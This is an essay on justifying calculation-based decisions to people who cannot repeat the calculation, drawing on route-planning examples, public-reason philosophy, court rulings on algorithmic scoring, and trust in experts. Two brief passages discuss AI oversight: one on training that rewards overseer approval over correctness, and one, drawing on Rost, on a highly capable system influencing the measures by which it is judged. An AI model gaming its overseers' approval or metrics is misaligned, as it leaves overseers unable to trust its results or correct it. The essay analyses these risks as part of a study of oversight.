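# Can a decision reached by intensive calculation be justified to people who could not repeat the calculation?

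## What it takes to justify a calculated decision

Many decisions rest on calculations that the people affected could not repeat. Hospitals use scoring programs to help rank patients waiting for a kidney, school districts use computers to draw up bus routes and starting times, and engineers use pages of stress calculations to decide whether a bridge stays open. Someone then has to justify the result to people who did not see the calculations and could not have followed them. Political philosophers have long asked what a decision-maker owes to those people, and researchers on expertise, mathematicians, computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists have faced versions of the same question. It also arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose outputs human overseers have to approve or reject without being able to redo the work.

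The *audience* for a decision is the people to whom someone must justify it and who could not repeat the calculation behind it. Often they can judge only whether the decision sounds reasonable. This is a weak test, since wrong answers can sound reasonable too, but it is hard to say what could replace it.

### A round trip through 20 towns

A small example shows most of the difficulty of justifying a calculated decision. A planner has to send a library van through 20 towns and back to its starting point. She announces a route and says that it is 940 km long and that no shorter one exists.

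Residents of the 20 towns could not realistically confirm this by measuring every route. From the starting town there are 19 choices for the next stop, 18 for the one after that, and so on, which makes 19! orders. This counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different routes, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion routes a second would need roughly two years. Better algorithms avoid listing every route. William Cook's *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* (2017) describes a method from 1962 whose running time grows in proportion to n²2ⁿ for n towns. For 20 towns that is about 420 million steps, which the same computer could finish in less than half a second. This makes the calculation practical for the planner, but a resident working by hand at one step a second, without sleep, would still need 13 years.

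The planner's announcement also combines different kinds of claim. Anyone with a road atlas can check that the route is 940 km long by adding up its 20 legs. The claim that no route is shorter covers every other possible route, so nobody can confirm it by examining hers alone. A resident who finds a 935 km loop can refute it in a few minutes, but failing to beat 940 km in fifty tries is very little evidence for it. John Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes the general point that finding a solution proves one exists, while proving that none exists requires knowing when the search has gone far enough.

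People can find the right answer without being able to show that it is right. In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest round trip through 33 American cities. Several contestants sent in what later turned out to be the shortest route, as William Cook recounts, and two of the winners had found it with a hit-or-miss procedure. Nobody at the time knew for certain that it was the shortest. Eight years earlier, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954) had solved a larger case, with 49 cities, in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*. They had a tour of 12,345 miles and a proof that no tour could be shorter. Their proof worked as a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets someone check a result with far less work than finding it took.

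Somebody decided that we should want the shortest route. They chose distance as the *objective*, the quantity that the calculation makes as large or as small as possible. They could have chosen driving hours instead, or the number of readers who can get to the van after school, and more computing power could not have settled which to choose.

A true announcement can also mislead. The planner might rule out the roads that flood and reserve Thursday for the market town, and only then look for the shortest loop among those left. If she announces "We chose the shortest", her listeners may think she ignored everything else.

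So the planner faces three obstacles in justifying her decision to her audience. One is *verification asymmetry*, a difference in effort between finding a result and checking it, or in the ability of two parties to check it. The asymmetry can help the audience when checking is easier than solving. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts with sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Wei also describes cases where checking takes as much work as solving, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and cases where it takes far more. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. The effort of checking can also change, since a competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to mark once the marker has an answer key.

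The second obstacle is disagreement about values, which better checking does not help with. A resident can accept all the planner's figures and still think that a library van exists for readers without cars, who may be better served by a longer route. The last obstacle is that people can misunderstand plain explanations, which can keep a planner from justifying a route even when it is right and everyone shares its objective.

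### Reproducing, checking, explaining, justifying, persuading

People use these words almost interchangeably when they argue about such decisions, although any one of these things can happen without the rest.

To *reproduce* a result is to carry out the whole calculation again and get the same answer. A clerk can reproduce the 940 km route by running the planner's program overnight, without knowing how the program works or testing its distance table. If the table still includes a bridge that closed last year, the second run will return the same useless route. Rerunning the program gives nobody in the towns a reason to accept the route.

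*Checking* a result means testing whether it is right without repeating the calculation. The resident who adds up the 20 legs of the route has checked its length, but she does not know how the planner found the route and does not yet have a reason to want the van to follow it.

To *explain* a decision is to say how or why somebody reached it, and a *faithful explanation* states the considerations that actually produced the decision. Suppose the planner admits that she began at the depot and always went next to the nearest town she had not yet visited. Her explanation is faithful, but it counts against her route, because that rule often leaves a long trip home at the end and misses the shortest loop.

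To *justify* a decision to someone is to give them good reason to accept that it is right, or rightly made. Suppose that for fifteen years a rival firm has offered a reward to anyone who can shorten one of the planner's routes, and many have tried but nobody has succeeded. This is a *track record*, meaning past results used as evidence about the next one. A resident who hears of it has some reason to believe that the new route is the shortest, although she has checked nothing and does not know how the planner works. She may also dislike the planner and still not believe her. A track record is plainly some evidence, but people dispute how much it can justify.

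To *persuade* someone is to get them to accept the decision, on whatever grounds. The planner draws her route on a map, and it looks efficient because it forms a smooth ring that never crosses itself. If the van could travel in straight lines, the shortest loop would never cross itself, but neither would many longer ones, so a tidy drawing could persuade the whole meeting to accept a poor route. Persuasion is the only one of the five that a show of hands can measure, so it is tempting to treat a persuaded audience as evidence that the decision is justified.

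### Actual reasons and good reasons

Programmers noticed early that a program could explain its advice without justifying it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) discusses the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program could account for its advice by translating into English either its own code or a trace, the record of the steps it had run for a patient. The translation for calcium was roughly this: if the level in the blood is above 10, set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add high calcium to the list of reasons.

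This explanation is faithful because the routines translated it directly from the program's code. But it leaves out the reason for the rule, which a doctor would ask about. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. Digitalis has the same effect, and the two together can be dangerous. The programmer needed to know this to write the rule, but the program ran without it. Swartout compares the program to someone who can make a good cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

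He had some evidence of what users wanted. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered. He did not formally analyze these informal trials, so they show what sorts of questions arise but not how often. Some users asked how the program had arrived at a figure, which the translated code could show. Others asked why the program recommended lowering the dose for a while, which the code did not explain. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.) One user was confused when the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", not knowing that the word covered function that was abnormal but unchanging. The user had medical training and the question was in plain English, which suggests that plain wording alone will not prevent misunderstanding.

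Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the advisor. That program started from the goal of administering digitalis and worked down to single instructions, using medical facts and general principles, such as giving a patient less of a drug if something in the patient's condition makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded every step and used that record to answer doctors who asked why, so the reasons it gave to justify the advice were the ones that had shaped it. This is about the best one could hope for, but it depends on someone having written down the principles first.

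In other cases the two kinds of reason differ. Philosophers call a consideration that really favours an action a *normative* reason, or more simply a good reason, and the consideration on which somebody acted a *motivating* reason, or actual reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a government's actual reason might be that some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

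Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue from this distinction. Explaining a decision requires the actual reasons for it, which are mostly out of reach with a large learned model. The popular substitutes fit a simple model to the complicated one after the fact, which they consider rationalisation. Justifying a decision requires only good reasons, which people can supply by moral argument about who gains and who loses. Their main analogy is the appeal court, where a judge assesses whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound without trying to find out what really moved the trial judge. They also point to paracetamol, which people trust because of trials and regulators although nobody fully understands how it works. But full understanding can destroy trust. Everyone would lose confidence in a simple, transparent program for allocating organs if they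 could see that it marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

The argument succeeds for a single decision. If the 940 km route really is the best one for the towns, it stays the best even if the planner chose it because it passes her sister's café. The argument is less convincing for a series of decisions. The café's location has nothing to do with the towns' needs, so a route chosen the same way next year may serve the towns badly, and a resident who knows only the good reasons for this year's route has no warning of that. Babic and colleagues note in a footnote that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would matter on appeal, but they treat this as an extreme exception. How a decision was reached seems to matter more generally, whenever an audience has to decide whether to rely on the same person or machine again. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge that a justification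 can serve merely to placate the people who receive it.

### Who has to accept the decision

The justification that would satisfy an audience depends a good deal on who is in it. Another route planner with the same software can run the calculation again. If the problem grows until even she cannot repeat it, she can still judge whether the method is sound. The doctors who used the Digitalis Advisor could judge a medical reason but not a piece of code. Officials, such as the councillors who pay for the library van, may understand neither the method nor the proof, yet they approve the objective and have to defend it. The residents know the least about routing, but they know the towns best, including that the van is no use to schoolchildren at ten in the morning.

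Overseers of an AI system have a further problem, because their verdicts may be used to train it. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that developers can optimise almost anything they can measure. If they measure an overseer's approval, training will push the system towards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is correct. Wei's first condition for a verifiable task is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Everyone can agree on which of two routes for the van is shorter, but not on which objective the route should serve.

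Boston shows how easily officials and the people affected by a decision can fail to address each other's concerns. In December 2017 the city's public schools published starting times that a computer had worked out. One school would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), making mornings hard for the family of a three-year-old in its pre-kindergarten class. In the plan's favour, Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, reports that it would have raised the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to 94 percent. Parents objected, and the district never put the new times into effect. The education news site K-12 Dive reported that school leaders wanted more engagement with the community so that parents would understand the trade-offs.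 Sebastien Martin, one of the researchers behind the algorithm, told Sparks that it could show trade-offs but could not make a political decision.

The school leaders' remedy would address misunderstanding, while Martin's remark suggests a conflict of values. A parent whose child's school day now starts at 7:15 may understand the trade-off and still reject it. A better explanation would help parents who had misread the plan, but it would not resolve that parent's objection.

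There are four competing views about what a decision-maker should offer people who could not repeat the calculation. The views overlap in places. For example, someone could accept a short proof that the van's route is the shortest and still demand an open argument about whether the shortest route is best.

- People are owed reasons that they can assess for themselves, and a decision that affects them lacks justification until they have such reasons.
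- Well-placed trust is justification enough, provided that the audience has good grounds, such as a track record or a properly supervised institution, for relying on whoever did the calculation.
- A short check can stand in for the calculation, so that the audience needs neither the full working nor faith in the person who did it.
- Demanding public reasons makes decisions worse, because decision-makers then favour what they can easily defend over what their best judgement recommends.

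## The view that people are owed reasons they can assess themselves

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a scoring model called IMPACT to find its weakest schoolteachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and the research company that built it kept the details secret. Vredenburgh writes in *The Right to Explanation* that teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

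If decision-makers owe people reasons they can weigh for themselves, it would not have been enough for the city to answer that the scores were accurate, even if they were. The best argument for this is that the city was exercising power over the teachers. People are free to ignore a weather forecast, even a good one, but a teacher who thinks her score is nonsense loses her job anyway. The philosopher David Estlund gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the assumption that whoever knows best may give the orders. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes this to mean that even a demonstrably better decision-maker still has to show a right to decide.

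*Public Reason* (2006) sets out John Rawls's view of people who want the state to enforce their beliefs because those beliefs are true. Rawls thought that others must count this claim to truth as unreasonable, because anyone could make it for their own beliefs and nobody can show citizens generally that it is correct. A city that defends a secret score by calling it correct puts its teachers in much the same position as those other citizens. The comparison is a little unfair to the city, because an outsider with access to the model could look for mistakes in it, whereas no inspection can settle whether a religious revelation is genuine. The possibility of finding mistakes is a reason to open the model to inspection.

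Accuracy may not even win acceptance. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) points to social media companies, which gave far more people the means to publish but still faced a revolt over a handful of firms deciding what everyone sees. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightly. The example shows that useful systems can lack legitimacy in this sense, but not that the public's objections were good.

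### Rawls on publicity and public reason

Rawls (2005) gave this view its best-known form in *Political Liberalism*. He starts from the fact that free people will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and what makes a life good, however carefully they think. They still live under one set of laws, which the state enforces on everyone. He concludes that citizens may use the state's power over one another only under a constitution whose essentials they can all reasonably be expected to endorse as free and equal people. He makes no exception for people who hold that religious or philosophical truth overrides what is politically reasonable. He calls their doctrine politically unreasonable and thinks no further reply is needed.

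His *publicity condition* concerns what citizens can know about the principles that govern them, and it has three levels. At the first, citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that the others accept them too, and have good grounds for believing that their main institutions satisfy them. At the second, citizens must also be able to support the general beliefs behind those principles, about how people behave and how institutions work, by methods of inquiry that they all recognise. At the third, the full justification is available to anyone who wants it, although most people will never read it.

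*Public reason* is the requirement that political decisions rest on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. When citizens and officials argue about basic political questions, Rawls wants them to rely on common-sense beliefs, generally accepted ways of reasoning, and uncontroversial scientific methods and conclusions. They may not argue from the whole truth as they understand it through their own religion or philosophy. He also excludes elaborate economic theories, such as general equilibrium theories (which model all the markets in an economy at once), if these are in dispute.

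The words "if these are in dispute" matter for calculated decisions because Rawls lets a citizen rely on specialists' conclusions when they agree, even if she could not repeat their work. When economists disagree about a theory she cannot follow, she has no means of deciding whom to believe. But Rawls also says that the knowledge behind political principles should rest, as far as possible, on plain truths that citizens generally accept or have access to. It is unclear what he would say about a calculation that every specialist accepts but no layperson can follow.

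Suppose an electoral commission has a computer draw a country's voting districts to split as few towns as possible. The program produces a map and reports that it splits eleven towns and that no lawful map splits fewer. Both claims could probably count as public reasons, provided nobody competent disputes the method. The commission would still have to argue in ordinary terms that keeping towns whole matters more than, say, having close races. If it had instead chosen its map using a turnout forecast that political scientists dispute, the forecast would be in the same position as the disputed economic theory.

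Most calculated decisions matter less than an electoral map, and public reason does not strictly apply to them. *Public Reason Revisited*, an essay Rawls published in 1997, limits the idea to fundamental political questions and to people who hold or seek public office. This clearly excludes a library van's route and probably excludes Boston's school starting times. Rawls thought it usually desirable to settle lesser questions by public reasons too, but he did not insist on it. So someone who believes that the parents in Boston were entitled to reasons needs a further argument.

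### Shareable, accessible and intelligible reasons

Philosophers who accept this view disagree about what makes a reason public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes their shared aim as justifying power to people "by their own lights", which could mean several things. Kevin Vallier, partly in work with Gerald Gaus, distinguished three requirements, which differ in whom a reason has to count for and by whose standards.

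The most demanding standard is that a reason be *shareable*, meaning that members of the public must regard it as a good reason for every one of them, by standards they hold in common. The commission's reason for its map is that no lawful map splits fewer towns. A voter who does not care whether towns are split has no reason to want the map, so the commission fails this test whether or not anyone examines the program, and more computing power would not help.

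A reason is *accessible* if members of the public can see, again by common standards, that it is a good reason for the person who offers it. They need not be moved by it. This requirement suits the commission better, because few standards are more widely shared than arithmetic. A voter who doesn't care whether towns are split can still grant that the computer's finding supports the map, given the commission's aim.

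But she can grant this only if she can tell that the finding is sound, and, as with the van's route, she could never rule out every alternative by hand. Theorists usually deal with such limits by asking what citizens would accept if they were somewhat better informed and more careful than they are. The result then depends heavily on how much better. A voter given a free afternoon still couldn't assess the finding, but if she had unlimited time and perfect concentration, she could assess every sound calculation, and the standard would exclude none of them. It seems to me that a reason only this imaginary voter could assess doesn't help the actual one, and the view was attractive because it offered people reasons they could assess themselves.

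The weakest standard is that a reason be *intelligible*, meaning that others can see why it is a good reason for the person offering it, given that person's own standards. The commission meets this standard easily, but so would a ruler who consulted an oracle and sincerely believed in it. Gaus and Vallier can accept such a weak standard because they do not let one person's reason settle the matter for anyone else. In *The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity* (2009), they argue that a law is justified when each person has sufficient reason of their own to accept it, even if those reasons differ. One voter might accept the map because her town stays whole, and another because a friend who understands the program has vouched for it. This view, called *convergence*, allows a calculation to be justified to people who could not follow any of it, but it also gives a veto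 to anyone who lacks sufficient reason to accept the result.

*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* rejects both of the other standards in favour of accessibility, and reads Rawls as having held it too. Accessibility looks like a sensible compromise for laws that rest on ordinary arguments, but it doesn't specify how much ability to assume the audience has when a decision rests on calculation. Whether the commission's map meets the standard depends on that assumption.

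### Reasons that people can use

According to Vredenburgh, people have an interest in *informed self-advocacy* when an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically leave it. This includes being able to tell the people who make the rules what they need and value, to plan their lives around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. The interest is strongest in hierarchies that people cannot avoid, such as the courts, or that control things they can hardly do without, such as credit. Punishment is the clearest case, because most people think it legitimate only if the offender had the chance to obey the law, and nobody can deliberately obey a rule they have no way of knowing.

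To object to a rule or its application, a person needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know what tends to bring about the result the rule rewards. A borrower, for example, would want to know what generally enables people to repay their loans, and whether the lender gives more weight to income or to existing debts. Vredenburgh demands less than Rawls, saying explicitly that an explanation need not give every citizen sufficient reason to endorse the rule. A teacher could therefore receive the full explanation she is owed and still think the policy wrong.

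Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not an adequate substitute for an explanation, though it might be easier to provide. Behm applied for a string of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that polices it. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and without the employers' reasons for using the test, they would not know whether a red score was grounds for complaint.

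The case also counts against a common way of deciding when to require explanations. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, observe that explanations take time which doctors or officials could spend on other work. They find that society generally demands one only when a decision affects someone else, when it would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, and when there is reason to suspect that it was. This is sensible where the people affected can recognise a suspicious result. Behm, on his own, might never have had reason to suspect a mistake, and he needed an explanation more than someone who could have spotted the problem without help.

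Providing explanations that people can use is still a serious difficulty for Vredenburgh. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needed to know, and an accurate one may be useful only to people who can hire an expert. Writing a separate explanation for each person would burden decision-makers too much. She would instead require a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people understand it. An institution could keep using a complicated model to make decisions and explain them with simpler rules, even if those rules only approximately describe the model.

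Vredenburgh's best example is an Australian government program that looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between January and June, then loses her job and claims benefits. The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and could demand repayment of money she did not owe. Anyone who hears how the method works can see what is wrong with it, without knowing the computer code or the motives of the officials who ordered it. Like Babic and colleagues, Vredenburgh thinks that accountability usually doesn't require the actual reasons behind a particular decision.

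Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. The duty to explain is therefore owed to the political community as well as to the person who lost the job or the loan. Even if every teacher in Washington had been happy with her own score, voters would still have had grounds to ask how the city chose which teachers to fire.

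Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most of this. They argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, and none that derives from public reason either. But they accept that explanations are sometimes valuable. This suggests a weaker position that is easier to defend, namely that people have a claim to whatever lets them find and correct mistakes, and that an explanation is often, but not always, the best way to do this. For example, a teacher whose score is based on another class's test results needs someone to notice the mix-up, and a general justification of the evaluation method would not help her.

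### What courts and legislators have required

Houston's school district rated teachers with a "value-added" model called EVAAS, which compares pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results. The software company SAS owned the model and kept its workings secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas let the teachers' due process claim go forward to trial. It found that they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, although the district could dismiss them for low scores. Even the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, so the district did not promptly fix known errors.

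The court let SAS keep its trade secrets. It reasoned that if a public body makes decisions about people's jobs with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. It rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all. So the court's objection was that nobody outside the company could check the arithmetic, and a high-level account of the rules would not have met it. A teacher could have understood the idea behind value-added scoring perfectly, since it takes a minute to explain, and still not have known whether someone had entered the wrong pupils. The case never went to trial, because the district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

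The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had reached a more permissive result a year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The program's seller would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could see the score and check the answers and criminal records behind it, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it ordered that judges receive written warnings about the program's secrecy and limitations.

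Rost considers the court's warnings an admission that the conditions for legitimacy were not fully met. He also thinks the division between a program that informs and a judge who decides can work when the program is only modestly more capable than the judge. That may be too generous even for COMPAS, because a judge who is told that a defendant is "high risk", but not how the program reached that rating, has no good way to decide how much weight to give it. The court warned judges to be careful with the score but did not say which way it is likely to be wrong.

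Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, a debate that *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* records. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

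The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible to her. The information is meant to let a person give her side and contest the decision, and she cannot do that with a formula she cannot understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had listed this among the main things that people want from an explanation. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

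This is stricter than *Loomis* about what a company must tell the people it scores, and it also differs from the Houston ruling. The teachers wanted the means to verify their scores, and a full set of equations might well have been what their expert needed. The Austrian customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand, which might not be enough for her to catch an error. Someone who is told that a higher income would have changed the result can check whether the firm had her income right, but not whether a higher income would really have changed it.

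The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so December 2027 is the safer date for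 anyone hoping to use it.

A right to reasons is of limited use to people who cannot tell whether those reasons are legally adequate. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested explanations that California counties had given to people who applied for food assistance. Working from 50 appeal decisions, they used a language model to turn the eligibility rules into formal logic and a second program to check whether each explanation was consistent with the rules and the facts of the case. Some explanations that looked reasonable or complete violated the legal requirements. The counties may still have decided those cases correctly, since a correct decision can come with a bad explanation. Because every case came from an appeal, the sample also cannot show how common the problem is in ordinary letters. But these explanations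 are supposed to let applicants object, and it is doubtful that many applicants could have found the faults by reading them.

### Reasons for the institution and its rules

No government could write a new argument for every decision, and courts seldom ask it to. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that an American agency has to explain a new policy in public when it adopts it. When the agency later applies the policy to someone, a court will usually presume that the decision was correct unless there is evidence against it. Many people think justification ought to work this way. They hold that the public needs good reasons for having an institution and for its rules, but not for each decision.

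Central banks are the usual example. Hardly anyone could reproduce the forecasts behind a quarter-point rise in interest rates, but most people can understand why politicians facing an election should not set the rate, and why a bank with a published inflation target might do it better. They can also see whether inflation is near the target. The bank publishes its minutes, its head answers questions from legislators who have economists to advise them, and politicians can appoint somebody else when the head's term ends. Similarly, a patient who could not read the statistics from a drug trial can understand why a health regulator demands trials, and why it does not leave the verdict to the company that sells the drug.

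This reply answers the complaint about cost, and it fits what Lazar says about explaining power to a whole community. It also leaves room for expertise. But it does little for people affected by individual mistakes. Houston's policy of rewarding teachers whose pupils improved was easy to understand, but that didn't help a teacher whose score was wrong. Abiri accepts that institutions cannot always explain single decisions, and proposes that they publish stable principles for the system, send short letters in plain language when the stakes are high, and let people have their cases reviewed. Review seems the most important of these, because it can correct a mistake even if the person affected never understands how it happened.

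Even when the experts are human, an institution's rules can become as hard to explain as its decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes them hard for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. Courts have generally responded by demanding more procedure and asking whether a decision is plausible, rather than whether it is right. A recent revision of the American standard for fine particles in the air took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement". Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations in a case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with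 the agency."

Rost argues that the reply gets weaker as the gap in ability widens, and would fail altogether for an artificial system far more capable than any human institution. Overseers hold a central bank to account by seeing what it does, making it answer for its decisions, and replacing the people in charge. These checks are fairly independent. A bank with uninformative minutes may still face tough questions in the legislature, and politicians can replace its governor even if they did not understand the answers. But each check depends on overseers being able to judge for themselves how well the bank is doing. If they lose that ability, Rost argues, all the checks fail together.

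Rost gives two reasons why the public could not always judge a very capable system by its results, even though anyone can read an inflation figure. The system would change the world it was acting in, which would make it hard to work out what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures by which people judged it. Suppose such a system ran the health service and waiting times fell by half. Officials would want to know whether patients were better off or whether the system had found a way of keeping people off the list, and they might be able to find out only from the system itself.

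Part of this argument is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. It is uncertain whether any actual system will create such a gap, and in which fields. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second kind would permanently defeat public reason, and he concedes that his conclusion changes considerably if the problem is the first kind. His case also involves a single system. Several systems that checked one another might be easier to control, but people would need reason to believe that the systems were not making the same mistakes.

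Caputo is more hopeful, because overseers can use AI as well. A legislator's staff could have a model read the whole record behind an air-quality standard and pick out the assumptions on which the final number depends. This would narrow the gap between an agency and the people who supervise it, and it may be the most practical proposal for human agencies. But with a system as capable as the one Rost imagines, the staff would have to rely on a second calculation they could not repeat to judge the first. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes themselves. It could then be used to forecast floods, since everyone can see afterwards whether the river rose, but probably not to decide how a country should divide its spending between the old and the young.

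## The view that well-placed trust is justification enough

People can judge a flood forecaster by checking whether the river rose as she predicted, even if they can't follow her calculations. If her forecasts have been reliable, they have grounds for trusting the next one. Supporters of this view think such grounds can justify many calculated decisions, including ones whose reasons the audience could never assess. Because trust can be misplaced, supporters have to explain what makes it reasonable.

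### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. In some cases he might never manage it. After struggling with first-year calculus, he doubted that he could ever master the mathematics behind relativity.

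Hardwig argues that beliefs held on trust can still be rational. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B does not, but B has good reasons to think that A has done the necessary inquiry. Then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could not understand A's evidence. Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to call beliefs like B's irrational, because people would then become less rational as their society learned more and each of them had to take more on trust.

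He also argues that refusing to defer to experts is often the less rational choice. A patient who doubts his doctor can ask other doctors about her, but then he is relying on more experts. If he reads up on his illness and makes his own diagnosis, he replaces a judgement based on years of training with one based on a weekend of reading. The patient can raise objections, but only someone with medical training can tell whether they are good. He may have to accept that an objection fails "even though it still seems good to him". Anyone who thinks people are owed reasons they can assess will find this hard to accept.

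Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed them. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number, and none could have reproduced the whole result. Unless trust can justify belief, most of them were not justified in believing their own paper.

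Hardwig thinks a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what she is talking about, not evidence for her claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this, and seems right to. If a doctor's diagnoses are correct nine times in ten, her opinion is evidence about whether a patient has a disease, because it should change how likely he thinks that is.

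Hardwig allows some exceptions to deference. A layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and nobody can say which of them are best, he thinks the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that is not rational.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig is too pessimistic about people who face conflicting experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between the experts, but each kind requires the novice to be able to judge something already.

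Suppose two engineers calculate whether an old road bridge can still carry lorries and reach opposite conclusions. A councillor who gave up mathematics at sixteen has to decide which of them to believe.

The councillor could listen to the two engineers argue. She will seldom be able to tell whether their technical premises are true, or how strongly those premises support the conclusions, but she may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other lets several pass. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that debating practice can make people look better informed than they are. The councillor therefore has to be able to tell a real answer from a fluent evasion, and researchers have since tested this ability in experiments.

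She could look at the engineers' qualifications, or ask other specialists to rate them. Goldman treats both as a form of agreement among experts, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. This evidence is useful only if she can judge the examiners, because even a college of astrology can award diplomas.

She might also find out that one engineer regularly works for a haulage company. Goldman thinks novices can often get this sort of information more easily than the other sorts. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of this difference could arise because companies prefer to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. To use such evidence, the councillor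 has to know who is paying and judge whether the payment is likely to affect the advice. A bias shared by the whole profession would be much harder for her to discover, because every engineer she consulted would have it.

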